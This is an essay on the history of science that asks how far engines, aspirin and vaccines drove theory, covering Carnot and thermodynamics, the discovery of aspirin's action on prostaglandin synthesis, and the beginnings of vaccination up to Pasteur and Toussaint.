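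Baracca sees Watt as a forerunner of physics and finds the beginnings of the second law of thermodynamics in his 1769 patent, because it called for one hot vessel and one cold one. That probably reads too much into the patent. Watt's stated purpose was to use less steam, which doesn't show that he realised every heat engine needs a temperature difference to run. Still, he had built an engine whose hot and cold parts were separate, and Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, thinks this made Carnot's analysis possible.

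### Carnot's argument

Sadi Carnot, a 28-year-old military engineer, published his only book in 1824. Carnot and Kelvin's *Reflections on the motive power of heat* contains an English translation of it and an 1849 account of the theory by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Engineers had been improving steam engines for over a century, but Carnot thought they were still working "almost by chance". He wanted to know how much work a given amount of heat could produce, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam.

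Carnot also thought steam engines were a poor place to look for the answer, because the process in a real engine is incomplete and its principles are hard to make out. He proposed to consider the process "independently of any mechanism or any particular agent", so his engineering question led him to study an imaginary machine.

Like most physicists of the time, Carnot assumed that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that could not be created or destroyed. In his account, the fire supplied caloric to the boiler, and the steam carried it to the condenser, where all of it passed into the cooling water. Since the engine used up no caloric, Carnot attributed the work to the fall in temperature. He thought caloric could drive a machine as it moved from a hot body to a cold one, much as water can as it flows from a high pond to a low one.

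An engine therefore needs something cold as much as it needs a fire. Caloric can also flow from hot to cold without doing any work, as it does when a hot body touches a cold one. The best possible engine would avoid this waste, so its working substance would change temperature only by expanding or being compressed.

Carnot's ideal engine consists of some air in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body and a cold body. After a first stroke to get it going, it repeats four steps:

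1. The air touches the hot body and expands. It draws in enough heat to keep its temperature constant.
2. The operator takes the hot body away. The air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives up heat and stays at the lower temperature.
4. The operator takes the cold body away. The piston compresses the air further, until it is as hot as the hot body again.

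Hot air pushes harder than cold air in the same space, so the air does more work in expanding than the piston does in compressing it. The difference is the engine's output. Since bodies at noticeably different temperatures never touch, the whole cycle could also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

Suppose Carnot's engine produces 10 units of work when 100 units of heat fall from the boiler to the condenser, and someone claims to have an engine that produces 12 from the same fall. The second engine could drive Carnot's in reverse. Carnot's engine would need only 10 of the 12 units of work to lift all the heat back up. The boiler and condenser would then be as they were, with 2 units of work left over, and the pair could repeat this forever without fuel. Carnot considered that impossible, so no engine can be better than his.

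This argument doesn't depend on steam. If an air engine and a steam engine are both reversible and run between the same two temperatures, neither can produce more work than the other from the same heat. The work they produce from a given amount of heat therefore depends only on those temperatures.

Carnot tested this conclusion as well as he could. He calculated that 1,000 units of heat falling from 1 °C to 0 °C would raise 1.395 cubic metres of water by one metre if the engine used air, and 1.290 if it used steam. At about 78 °C, the figures were 1.230 for alcohol vapour and 1.212 for steam. He took his data from other people's experiments on gases and vapours, and none of it came from running an engine. He got one number from the speed of sound, which depends on how much air warms up when it is suddenly compressed.

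Carnot did use engine records at the end of the book, to see how far real machines fell short. The best pumping engines in Cornwall raised 195 cubic metres of water by one metre for each kilogram of coal. He roughly estimated the maximum at 3,920, so these engines were getting about a twentieth of the work the coal could provide. Most of the loss came before the steam did any work, because a coal fire burns at over 1,000 °C and steam engines rarely worked above 160 °C. He recommended hotter steam at higher pressure, although boilers already burst often, and more expansion inside the engine, so that the steam would cool by doing work.

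### When heat turned out not to be conserved

The caloric theory was wrong, but it helped Carnot. Norton (2021) points out in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* that someone who starts from the idea that engines convert heat into work will naturally suppose that the best engine converts all of it. Carnot thought instead that heat only passed through the engine, so he gave the cold body a central place in his theory.

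In fact an engine does use up heat. If it takes 100 units from the boiler and does 10 units of work, measured in the same units, only 90 reach the condenser. This spoils Carnot's proof, as the same pair of engines shows:

| | If heat is conserved | If energy is conserved |
|---|---|---|
| Rival engine | Takes 100 from the boiler, delivers 100 to the condenser, does 12 of work | Takes 100 from the boiler, delivers 88 to the condenser, does 12 of work |
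| Carnot's engine, backwards | Takes 100 from the condenser, returns 100 to the boiler, uses 10 of work | Takes 90 from the condenser, returns 100 to the boiler, uses 10 of work |
| Result | 2 of work from nothing | 2 of work from 2 of heat in the condenser |

In the right-hand column the work does not come from nothing, so the rule against creating work no longer excludes the rival. The pair would still do work merely by cooling the condenser. A ship with such a machine could cross the ocean on heat drawn from the sea. Physicists needed a new principle to exclude it. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, assumed that heat does not pass from a cold body to a hot one unless something else changes too. In 1851 Thomson assumed that an engine cannot turn heat completely into work and leave everything else unchanged. The two assumptions are equivalent, and either one restores Carnot's conclusion.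 Physicists call them the second law of thermodynamics.

The later theory also gives a formula for the limit. It measures temperature from absolute zero, so that 100 °C becomes 373 degrees and 40 °C becomes 313. In a perfect engine, the heat shrinks in proportion to the temperature. If 373 units of heat enter at 373 degrees, one unit turns into work for every degree of the fall, and 313 units leave at 313 degrees. The engine has turned 60 units out of 373 into work, or about 16 per cent. In general, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

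e = 1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the hot body and Tc that of the cold one. With steam at 200 °C (473 degrees) and the same condenser, the limit is 1 − 313/473, or about 34 per cent. This is why hotter steam helps so much.

If heat were conserved, all 373 units in the first example would reach the lowest temperature, and they would produce about 65 units of work instead of 60. Carnot's theory was therefore nearly right for small temperature drops and less accurate for large ones.

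In 1849 Thomson compared several real engines with a perfect engine whose boiler was at 140 °C and whose condenser was at 30 °C. In a test reported in 1845, an engine at the Fowey Consols mine in Cornwall did 57.5 per cent as much work as the perfect one. Common engines did only 8.6 per cent as much. These percentages look much better than Carnot's figure of one twentieth partly because Thomson left out the large drop in temperature between the fire and the boiler.

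Thomson's limit was too high because he still assumed that heat was conserved. The modern formula gives a limit of about 27 per cent for those temperatures. His figures imply that the Fowey engine turned about 18 per cent of the heat in its steam into work, and the common engines less than 3 per cent. Cornish engineers had therefore reached about two-thirds of the limit when hardly anyone knew it existed.

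### A father's theory of machines

Norton mainly asks how Carnot thought of all this, and he finds much of the answer in the work of Carnot's father, Lazare. In 1783 Lazare published a general theory of machines that sought principles for every device that passes on motion, from levers to waterwheels. He treated collisions between perfectly hard bodies as the basic process. Such bodies do not bounce, so a collision generally destroys some of their *vis viva*, or "living force", which is mass times the square of speed.

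The *vis viva* lost in a collision grows with the square of the change in speed, so one hard collision destroys more of it than several gentle ones that add up to the same change. If a body of unit mass changes speed by 10 units in a single collision, it loses 100 units of *vis viva*. If it makes the same change in ten collisions of one unit each, it loses 10, and in a hundred collisions of 0.1 units each, it loses 1. Lazare concluded that a machine works best when its motion changes by imperceptible degrees.

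He also used the term "geometrical movements" for motions that can run equally well in reverse. For example, when a winch has a weight on each side and both ropes are taut, either weight can go up while the other comes down. But if one weight flies up so fast that its rope goes slack, the motion cannot be exactly reversed, because the rope would have to stretch.

Sadi's ideal engine follows Lazare's plan, with temperature differences in place of speed differences. Lazare wanted to avoid shocks between moving bodies, and Sadi wanted to avoid contact between bodies at noticeably different temperatures. For both, the most efficient process was one that could run backwards. Lazare wrote that if a water-powered machine took all the motion from the water without shocks, its form "would be of little consequence". Sadi said much the same about whether an engine used steam, air or alcohol.

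Norton thinks Lazare's example also encouraged his son to look for a general theory in the first place. He contrasts Sadi's book with Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine*, published in 1827 and for many years the standard work. Tredgold went through the engine part by part. He tabulated the properties of one liquid after another and concluded that water was the best. He advised readers on the width of steam pipes, since a wide pipe preserves the pressure but gives the steam more time to cool, and then moved on to boilers and furnaces.

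Carnot could say without such a survey that the choice of liquid makes no difference to the theoretical limit. But for practical use he rejected alcohol too, and recommended steam or air. Tredgold's method was sensible for someone who had to build an engine, but he could not have used it to answer Carnot's question about the limit.

The evidence that Lazare influenced Sadi is mostly that their theories resemble each other. When Sadi explains his aim, he praises the existing theory of machines that run on water, wind or muscle, because it covers every case with a few general principles, and he says that heat engines need a similar theory. Norton takes this as a description of Lazare's work, although Sadi does not name him there. Sadi's debt to Lazare seems very likely. Norton thinks we cannot know whether Sadi would have found his theory, or even looked for it, without his father's example.

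A sceptic could reply that the analogy was lucky. Lazare's hard bodies were a dead end in mechanics, and physicists later explained gases with molecules that bounce without any loss of energy. If enough people try doubtful analogies, a few will work, and historians will write about those. Norton has a partial answer. Both Carnots were analysing systems that waste something whenever an imbalance evens itself out abruptly, so the analogy had a real basis, and it survives when physicists correct the details on either side. Nobody has counted the failed borrowings, so this case doesn't show that borrowing from another field is a good bet, but that doesn't change where Carnot's ideas came from.

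Baracca traces Lazare's theory to Smeaton, who experimented on waterwheels in the 1750s to find out how to get the most work from them. Lazare extended Smeaton's criteria to all mechanical machines, and Sadi then applied similar criteria to heat. If Baracca is right, the idea that Sadi brought to the steam engine from outside came partly from inspecting a different machine.

### What engines supplied after Carnot

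Hardly anyone noticed Carnot's book until 1834, when Émile Clapeyron, another French engineer, restated its argument in mathematical form. He drew Carnot's cycle as a graph of pressure against volume. Watt's firm already had an instrument, the indicator, that drew this kind of graph on a working engine. A pencil moved up and down with the steam pressure while a board moved from side to side with the piston, so the pencil traced a closed loop.

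The area inside the loop is the net work the engine does in one cycle. If steam at a steady 100 kilopascals pushes a piston and expands by 0.01 cubic metres, it does 1,000 joules of work. Pushing the piston back against 60 kilopascals takes 600 joules, so the engine does a net 400 joules of work. On the graph, those 400 joules are the area of a rectangle 40 kilopascals high and 0.01 cubic metres wide.

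Robert Thurston, the editor of Carnot and Kelvin, credits Watt with Clapeyron's pressure-volume diagram, which physics students still draw. Watt's firm used an instrument called the indicator to trace such diagrams from a running engine, but did not advertise it. Historians are not sure how Clapeyron learned of it, though he had worked in Russia, where an English engineer saw one in use. If Clapeyron took the idea from the indicator, engine builders supplied part of the theory itself.

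Engines also created a demand for accurate data. In the 1840s Victor Regnault measured the pressure and latent heat of steam in Paris for the French government, which wanted better figures for steam-engine calculations. Thomson spent time in his laboratory in 1845–6, according to Saslow. He later used Regnault's results to calculate how much work a unit of heat can do for each degree it falls, at every temperature from 0 to 230 °C.

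If Carnot was right, this figure should be the same for every substance at a given temperature. Thomson compared his values for steam with those Clapeyron had derived for boiling ether, alcohol, water and turpentine, and found that they agreed to within about 5 per cent. Carnot's figure for air was about 12 per cent too low, which Thomson put down to poor data. Thomson had already used the theory in 1848 to propose a temperature scale based on the work that heat can do, so that a degree would no longer depend on how mercury or air expands.

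### Where the conservation of energy came from

The idea that heat and work can turn into each other owed much less to steam engines. Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician, sailed to the Dutch East Indies as a ship's doctor in 1840. When he bled sailors there, he noticed that the blood from their veins was unusually red. He inferred that the body burns less food in a hot climate because it loses less heat. This led him to think about how an animal's food supplies both its warmth and its work. Saslow notes that in 1842 Mayer was the first to publish the principle that energy is conserved.

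Mayer also estimated how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat. Air takes more heat to warm up when it is free to expand than when it is shut in a rigid container, and he reasoned that the extra heat becomes the work of pushing back the atmosphere. He calculated that warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes as much energy as lifting it 365 metres. The correct height is about 427 metres. Carnot had reached nearly the same result, 370 metres, in private notes before he died in 1832. The notes show that he had come to doubt caloric and was planning experiments like those Joule later performed, but his family did not publish the notes until decades later.

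James Joule came to the study of heat through electric motors. He found that a conductor heats up when it moves near a magnet, and that a liquid heats up when stirred. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned paddles in a container of water, which warmed the water very slightly. No caloric had flowed in, so the heat had to come from the work done by the weights.

Thomson wrote in 1849 that Joule's discoveries "seem to overturn" the common opinion about heat, but he kept Carnot's assumption for the time being. Joule had shown that work could become heat, and Thomson knew of no experiment in which heat disappeared and became work. He was also reluctant to give up a theory that had just passed several tests.

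Clausius saw that he could keep most of Carnot's theory and still accept Joule's. In 1850 he replaced the conservation of heat with the conservation of energy and added his assumption about heat passing from cold to hot. Saslow considers this the first modern theory of thermodynamics. Thomson followed in 1851. At Joule's suggestion, he assumed that the work a unit of heat can do per degree is inversely proportional to absolute temperature. In his own 1849 tables, the figure at 100 °C was 77 per cent of the figure at 0 °C, fairly close to the 73 per cent that Joule's rule gives.

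The rule leads to the efficiency formula, and also to a relation that Clausius derived in 1854 by a different route. In a perfect engine,

Qh/Th = Qc/Tc

where Qh is the heat that enters at the higher temperature and Qc the heat that leaves at the lower one. In the earlier example both sides equal 1, since 373 units enter at 373 degrees and 313 leave at 313. Clausius extended the relation to processes with any number of temperatures, and in 1865 he named the quantity that it keeps track of entropy. Chemists now use entropy to work out which reactions can happen, with no engine in sight.

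### Answers to the four questions

Carnot took his problem from engines, and Clausius still mentioned the steam engine in the title of his collected papers. Mayer is the main exception, since he started from observations of blood.

Only some of the ideas of thermodynamics came from studying engines. Carnot arrived at the fall of heat and the four-step cycle while trying to explain engines. Reversibility probably came from his father's theory of other machines, and the conservation of energy came from physiology and from experiments with magnets and stirred liquids. LeCun's claim that sciences are born from the study of artifacts therefore fits about half of thermodynamics, and only if "study" includes Carnot's reasoning about engines in general, which drew little on inspecting any particular engine.

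Few of the decisive observations involved a running engine. Watt learned how much steam an engine wasted by watching one run, and the indicator showed how much work an engine did. But Carnot, Thomson and Clausius relied on laboratory measurements of gases and vapours, and Joule's most important results came from experiments with a container of water.

The theory came too late to help Watt or the Cornish engineers improve their engines, but it did make a successful prediction. Carnot deduced that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, give off equal amounts of heat when compressed equally at constant temperature. Pierre Dulong later proposed the same law on experimental grounds, and Thomson regarded this as powerful confirmation. The theory took longer to lead to better engines. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel, who had learned Carnot's theory as a student, set out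 to build an engine that would come much closer to Carnot's limit on efficiency than steam engines did. He had to give up Carnot's exact cycle, but the high compression he chose for efficiency still ignites the fuel in diesel engines.

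## Aspirin: could the drug be explained before its target was known?

Carnot found the limit on heat engines while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid, but nobody explained aspirin without knowing how it acted in the body. Chemists knew the drug's structure before Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors could see that it relieved pain and fever. To explain how that structure produced these effects, researchers had to find aspirin's target, the molecule in the body on which a drug acts. They relied heavily on earlier studies of semen to identify the target in the 1970s.

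### From willow bark to a known molecule

In *The Uncertain Origins of Aspirin*, the epidemiologist Sean Harrison (2025) found very little original evidence for the ancient willow-bark remedies that popular histories often begin with. Distillations' *Aspirin* (2009), for example, traces them to Sumerian clay tablets and says Hippocrates told patients to chew the bark for fever and pain. The only use of willow Harrison could confirm in the works of Hippocrates was burning the leaves to fumigate the uterus after a miscarriage. Pliny and Dioscorides, writing in the first century, did recommend willow leaves for gout.

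Harrison also doubts that willow tea would have worked, but his calculation is a weaker reason for doubt than the lack of evidence in the ancient texts. Willow contains salicin, which the body turns into salicylic acid, and he calculates that even a strong cup would have no more effect than 87 milligrams of aspirin. A patient would need 41 cups to match the maximum daily dose of 3,600 milligrams, but few people with a headache take that much. On the same figures, three or four cups would match a 300-milligram tablet.

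The reliable record starts in 1763, when Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that he had treated about fifty people for fevers with powdered willow bark. He had poor reasons for trying it. The bark tasted as bitter as the Peruvian bark that doctors used against malaria, and willows grew in the damp places where fevers were common, which he took as a hint from Providence. Chemists extracted salicin from willow in the 1820s and made salicylic acid from it in 1838. By the 1870s a German factory produced salicylic acid cheaply, and doctors used it against rheumatic fever, although it irritated the stomach.

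In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, attached an acetyl group (two carbon atoms, three hydrogens and an oxygen) to salicylic acid, producing acetylsalicylic acid, or aspirin. His colleague Arthur Eichengrün later claimed to have ordered the work, and historians have not settled whether he did.

An aspirin molecule has only 21 atoms, and chemists knew how they were arranged. That knowledge was enough to manufacture the drug, but not to work out what it did in the body.

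Aspirin's structure even made it easy to overlook an important effect of the acetyl group itself. The body soon removes that group and leaves salicylic acid, so aspirin looked like a gentler way of giving patients an old drug. Distillations still describes it as a delivery system for salicylic acid.

### Early theories

Pharmacologists learned some of aspirin's effects by testing it on animals. Vane and Botting (2003), in *The mechanism of action of aspirin*, note that it relieves pain in inflamed tissue but not the pain of pinching a mouse's tail. By the mid-1960s there was also good evidence that it works at the site of the injury, rather than mainly on the nervous system's handling of pain, as morphine does. Drug companies used this sort of knowledge. According to *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond*, they took aspirin as a model for other drugs with similar effects, including phenylbutazone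 in the 1940s and indomethacin in the 1960s.

Explaining the effects was harder. Aspirin interferes with many enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in the body, and researchers proposed several of them as the target. Vane and Botting point out that most of these enzymes were affected only at drug concentrations higher than a patient's blood normally contains. They add that the drugs that inhibited an enzyme most strongly were often not the best at reducing inflammation, and that nobody could convincingly explain why blocking any of these enzymes should relieve pain, fever and swelling.

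### A substance in semen

The explanation of aspirin depended on a discovery in reproductive physiology. In the 1930s Ulf von Euler in Sweden and Maurice Goldblatt in Britain independently found that seminal fluid contains something that makes uterine muscle contract. Von Euler also found that it lowers blood pressure. *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology* (Aronson, 2020) quotes the 1935 paper in which von Euler "provisionally" named it prostaglandin. The name reflects a belief that it came from the prostate gland.

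Prostaglandin turned out to be a family of substances, which most tissues can make. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (1982) credits the main breakthrough to Sune Bergström, who purified two of them in the 1950s and determined their structures. He and his colleagues also found that the body makes them from unsaturated fatty acids, chiefly arachidonic acid, which is present in cell membranes. His student Bengt Samuelsson then traced the reactions involved. In 1965 Samuelsson and Erik Änggård showed that ground-up guinea-pig lung could turn arachidonic acid into prostaglandins in a test tube.

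None of these people was trying to explain aspirin, but by 1965 they had identified a class of substances and the starting material they are made from. They had also developed a laboratory preparation in which others could observe the conversion.

### Vane's cascade

John Vane, a British pharmacologist, had meanwhile found a quick way to detect substances that break down within minutes. He passed blood or salt solution over a series of tissues, each of which contracts or relaxes in response to particular substances. One arrangement that Aronson describes used two rabbit arteries, a cow's coronary artery, and strips of a rat's stomach and colon. A pen recorded each tissue's movement, and the pattern of movements indicated what the fluid contained. Blood could flow straight from an animal, over the tissues and back into a vein.

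In 1969 Priscilla Piper and Vane used this method to study allergic reactions. They took lungs from guinea pigs they had made allergic, kept salt solution flowing through them, and set off a reaction. The fluid leaving the lungs contained histamine, as they expected. It also contained prostaglandins and an unknown substance that made a strip of rabbit aorta contract, so they named it "rabbit aorta contracting substance". The amount halved about every two minutes, so only about 3 per cent would have been left after ten minutes, and a chemist with slower methods could easily have missed it.

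Piper and Vane then found that aspirin stopped the lungs from releasing the unknown substance. The output of prostaglandins fell too.

Vane later recalled that he understood the result over a weekend in 1971, while writing a review. Tissues in these experiments released far more prostaglandin than they contained at the start, so they had to be making more of it. Aspirin might therefore be stopping tissues from making prostaglandin, rather than from releasing it.

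He tested the idea on the Monday. He ground up guinea-pig lungs, spun out the debris, and added arachidonic acid with various amounts of aspirin, indomethacin or sodium salicylate. After 30 minutes at 37 °C, he used muscle strips to measure how much prostaglandin had formed. All three drugs reduced the amount, with larger doses having a greater effect. Indomethacin was the most potent and salicylate the least. Morphine, hydrocortisone and an antihistamine, which reduce pain, inflammation or allergy in other ways, had little or no effect.

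Two more papers appeared with Vane's in 1971. Bryan Smith and Al Willis, who worked in the same department, took blood from three colleagues before they swallowed 600 milligrams of aspirin and again an hour later. They separated the platelets, the cell fragments that clump to stop bleeding, and stimulated them with a clotting enzyme. The platelets taken after the aspirin released much less prostaglandin, but their release of other substances did not change consistently. In the third paper, Sergio Ferreira, Salvador Moncada and Vane reported that aspirin-like drugs also stopped a dog's spleen from releasing prostaglandins. The effect was therefore not limited to guinea pigs, lungs or test tubes.

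This theory fit the evidence much better than its predecessors. The drugs worked at concentrations found in patients' blood. Other researchers had already shown that prostaglandins cause fever in animals and produce signs of inflammation when injected into the skin, which explained why blocking them should help. The theory also explained aspirin's best-known side effect, stomach irritation, because prostaglandins help protect the stomach from its own acid.

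Vane's theory still did not easily explain salicylate, which was the weakest drug in his test tubes even though doctors had treated rheumatic fever with salicylic acid since the 1870s. Large doses may explain part of this discrepancy, but salicylates may also do something besides blocking prostaglandins. In 1978 a critic, M. J. H. Smith, was still arguing for another view of these drugs. Vane (1978), in *The mode of action of aspirin-like drugs*, accused him of "nibbling away at a few exposed edges" of a secure theory. Vane was right about the theory as a whole, though he was not a neutral judge of it.

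### Where the acetyl group goes

In the 1960s, several other researchers found that aspirin made healthy people bleed for slightly longer, while sodium salicylate did not. The acetyl group seemed the likely cause, since salicylate lacks one.

Al-Mondhiry, Marcus and Spaet (1970), in *On the Mechanism of Platelet Function Inhibition by Acetylsalicylic Acid*, tested this with acetic anhydride, an industrial chemical that also transfers acetyl groups to other molecules. It impaired clumping in much the same way as aspirin. They then made aspirin's acetyl group radioactive to see whether it transferred to the platelets. The radioactivity stuck to the platelets, but so did radioactivity from ordinary acetate, which platelets take up as part of their normal chemistry. They could not distinguish a transfer from aspirin from this normal uptake.

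Roth and Majerus (1975), in *The Mechanism of the Effect of Aspirin on Human Platelets*, succeeded by using more strongly radioactive aspirin and sorting the platelet proteins by size. Three proteins had picked up acetyl groups. Two of them kept picking up more as the dose rose, as many proteins do when there is enough aspirin. The third took up no more above a low concentration, about the same concentration that stops platelets from working properly. When Roth and Majerus put the radioactive label on aspirin's ring of carbon atoms instead, none of the label stuck to the proteins, so only the acetyl group had attached.

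They also gave three men 3 grams of aspirin over 16 hours, then took platelets from them at intervals and exposed the platelets to radioactive aspirin. In the first two samples, taken up to a day after the last dose, the third protein took up no radioactivity because the aspirin the men had swallowed already occupied every site. Uptake had partly recovered after three days and was back to normal by the thirteenth day. This matches the rate at which the body replaces platelets, which live for 8 to 12 days.

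Roth and Majerus suspected that the protein was cyclooxygenase, or COX, the enzyme that carries out the first step in making prostaglandins from arachidonic acid. In *Acetylation of prostaglandin synthase by aspirin*, Roth, Stanford and Majerus (1975) used the seminal vesicles of sheep and cattle, which are rich in COX. Aspirin acetylated a single protein of the same size, at the same concentration and speed at which it inhibited the enzyme.

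Vane's discovery had not explained why a small dose of aspirin affects platelets for days after the drug has gone. The acetyl group explained this, because it disables the enzyme permanently and a cell has to make more enzyme to recover. Most cells can do this, but platelets have no nucleus and make very little new protein. The body replaces only about a tenth of its platelets each day, so a small daily dose can keep the enzyme disabled in nearly all of them.

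It was still unclear why platelets without working COX clump less. According to *Measurement of Thromboxane Biosynthesis in Health and Disease*, the explanation came only with the discovery of thromboxane A2, a short-lived substance that platelets make using COX and that causes them to clump. Samuelsson's group identified it in 1975. It was the same substance that had made Vane's rabbit aorta contract six years earlier.

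### A second enzyme and a picture of the first

In the late 1980s several groups noticed that cells made more COX when exposed to interleukin-1, a protein involved in inflammation. Dan Simmons and colleagues found the reason in 1991. While studying genes that respond to signals for cell division, they discovered a second gene for the enzyme. The original enzyme, now called COX-1, is present in many tissues all the time and makes the prostaglandins that protect the stomach. Cells make much of the second enzyme, COX-2, only when something such as inflammation prompts them to. Aspirin's main benefit and its main side effect could therefore come largely from different enzymes, which nobody had known in 1971.

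In 1994 the crystallographers Daniel Picot, Patrick Loll and Michael Garavito published the structure of sheep COX-1, which has a long, narrow channel leading to the place where the reaction happens. In 1995 they published the structure of the enzyme after treatment with a close relative of aspirin. The group that the drug had attached to the enzyme sat in the channel, where it would keep arachidonic acid out. Biochemists had inferred by 1990 that this group obstructed arachidonic acid, so the crystals confirmed the mechanism and showed its geometry. The channel in COX-2 is slightly wider. Vane and Botting explain that arachidonic acid can still get past the acetyl group there, but the enzyme turns it into something other than a prostaglandin.

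### When did someone explain aspirin?

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses aspirin to illustrate what he calls "intellectual debt". People incur this debt when they use something that works before they know why. He dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and its explanation to 1995, so in his account the debt took about a century to pay off. The date is defensible only for someone who wants to know how the acetyl group physically blocks the enzyme. Other questions had answers sooner:

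| Question | Answered in | Years after 1897 |
|---|---|---|
| Why does one drug relieve pain, fever and inflammation? | 1971 | 74 |
| Why does a small dose affect platelets for days? | 1975 | 78 |
| Why might another drug relieve inflammation but spare the stomach? | 1991 | 94 |
| How does the acetyl group stop the enzyme? | 1995 | 98 |

Most people would say aspirin had been explained by 1971 or 1975. Someone with a stricter standard could say the explanation is still unfinished, given the doubts about salicylate.

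The comparison with debt is also misleading because it implies that scientists could have explained aspirin sooner by trying harder, as a borrower can usually pay sooner. Nobody could have explained it in 1900, because nobody had heard of prostaglandins. The main explanation came only six years after Samuelsson and Änggård showed how to make prostaglandins from lung tissue.

Zittrain's argument about the risks is stronger. He worries that as unexplained drugs multiply, so do the combinations that could be harmful. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Someone who knows how the drugs work can tell which pairs to test first. Ibuprofen, for example, also blocks COX, but only temporarily. If a patient takes it shortly before aspirin, it can occupy the channel until most of the aspirin has gone, so the platelets recover much sooner than after aspirin alone. This interaction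 is easy to understand if you know the target, but hard to guess from the two drugs' structural formulas.

### Where the explanation came from

Of the four questions, the one about what raised the problem has no single answer. How aspirin worked had been a puzzle since 1899, but the people who discovered prostaglandins were interested in reproduction and fatty acids, and Piper and Vane were studying allergy.

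The central concepts came from outside, from von Euler, Bergström and Samuelsson, who were not trying to explain aspirin when they introduced them. Vane himself drew this lesson in his speech at the 1982 Nobel banquet, which strongly supports Bush's argument. As quoted in VUMC News, a publication of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, he urged governments to support people who study snake venom or seminal fluid, because such "improbable beginnings" may lead to new types of drugs some twenty years later.

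The decisive observations came from studying what aspirin did. Vane added it to lung tissue, Smith and Willis gave it to their colleagues, and Roth and Majerus followed its acetyl group to a single protein. Al-Mondhiry and colleagues found part of the explanation without knowing the drug's target. Before anyone had connected aspirin with prostaglandins, they had good evidence that the acetyl group mattered, but they could not say which molecule received it. With only his muscle strips, Vane might likewise have found that aspirin blocked some unknown substance, but he would have had trouble guessing that it blocked an enzyme without the earlier work on arachidonic acid.

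Aspirin was also a tool for inspecting the body, because it disables one part of it. If a low dose of aspirin stops some process, prostaglandins or their relatives are probably involved. The Nobel Assembly said Vane's discovery had given prostaglandin researchers a "useful tool", and Roth and Majerus proposed using radioactive aspirin to find where in the body prostaglandins are made.

### What the explanation made possible

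The explanation led to both better drugs and new predictions. Doctors had not known why some women have severe menstrual pain. By 1982, according to the Nobel Assembly, the likely cause was too much prostaglandin in the uterus, and drugs that block its production relieved the pain. The findings about platelets also gave doctors a good reason to try low doses of aspirin against heart attacks. However, a large trial that showed in 1988 that aspirin saved lives did more than the mechanism to persuade doctors. Harrison reports that British hospitals gave aspirin to 10 per cent of heart attack patients in 1987 and to over 90 per cent in 1989.

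The discovery of COX-2 gave drug companies a precise goal of blocking that enzyme while leaving COX-1 alone. Philip Needleman, who had studied under Vane, helped develop celecoxib, sold as Celebrex. Harrison dates the drug to 1993, two years after the discovery of the COX-2 gene and two years before Zittrain's date for the explanation of aspirin. Celecoxib and its rival rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, reduced inflammation with less damage to the stomach, as the theory predicted.

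But Vioxx also increased the risk of heart attacks, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. The usual explanation is that platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while COX-2 helps to make prostacyclin, which opposes it. A drug that blocks only COX-2 therefore reduces prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane. Researchers still disagree about where in the body the protective prostacyclin is made.

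In 1982 the Nobel Assembly described the balance between thromboxane and prostacyclin and warned that disturbing it could start a clot. Vane had led the discovery of prostacyclin, yet in 2003 he and Botting still expected the new drugs to have fewer severe side effects than the old ones, and did not mention the risk of clots. They knew the target down to a single amino acid, but it took large clinical trials to show how blocking it would affect patients' hearts.

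## Vaccines: how much of immunology came from studying them?

Doctors had been vaccinating people for most of a century before anyone proved that a microbe causes an infectious disease, and they did not know how a vaccinated body resists infection. Immunology, the study of the body's defences, later explained this. Much of the field grew out of experiments on immunised animals, but some of its central ideas came from a zoologist's study of digestion and from the theory of evolution.

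### Jenner's one vaccine

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, took fluid from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of eight-year-old James Phipps. Cowpox is a mild disease that milkers caught from cows. Some weeks later Jenner did the same with matter from a smallpox sore. This normally caused at least a mild case of smallpox, but the boy stayed well. Jenner tried the procedure on other children and published his results in 1798.

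*Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine* (Smith, 2005) quotes a remark by Louis Pasteur that people where Jenner practised already knew that cowpox protected them from smallpox. Jenner tested the belief, but he could not say what cowpox matter contained or why it should protect anyone from a different disease. He also could not make a vaccine against anything else, and eighty years later doctors still had only the one. Smallpox happens to have a mild relative, and nobody knew how to make a mild relative of cholera or anthrax.

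### Pasteur's weakened microbes

Pasteur was a chemist who took up fermentation when beet-alcohol producers in Lille asked him for help. Cavaillon and Legout (2022), in *Louis Pasteur*, name seven people who had connected yeast with fermentation before he did. Pasteur then argued that living microbes cause fermentation, and he identified some that spoil wine. This suggested that microbes might also make animals ill. In 1876 Robert Koch, a German doctor, proved that a microbe causes anthrax, a disease that killed many sheep and cattle. Germ theory was therefore outside theory for vaccines, although it owed a good deal to the study of other useful products, beer and wine.

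Once researchers could grow a microbe in a flask, they could also try to weaken it there. In 1880 Pasteur announced a vaccine against chicken cholera, which he made by leaving cultures exposed to air for more than two or three months. Cavaillon and Legout use his notebooks to reject the popular story that he found the method by accident when a culture went stale during his summer holiday in 1879. In January 1880 he was still asking himself at what stage the microbe would vaccinate a hen.

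Pasteur's theory of immunity also came from his cultures. A microbe stops growing when it has used up some nutrient in the flask. He supposed that a weakened microbe likewise uses up a scarce nutrient in the body, leaving none for later microbes. A dead microbe could not vaccinate anyone under this theory, because it consumes no nutrients. But in July 1880 the veterinarian Henri Toussaint reported that he had protected dogs and sheep with anthrax bacteria killed by heat. Four vaccinated dogs survived four injections of live anthrax each, while four unvaccinated dogs died after the first. Pasteur wrote to a colleague that the news "overturns all the ideas I had on viruses, vaccines etc."

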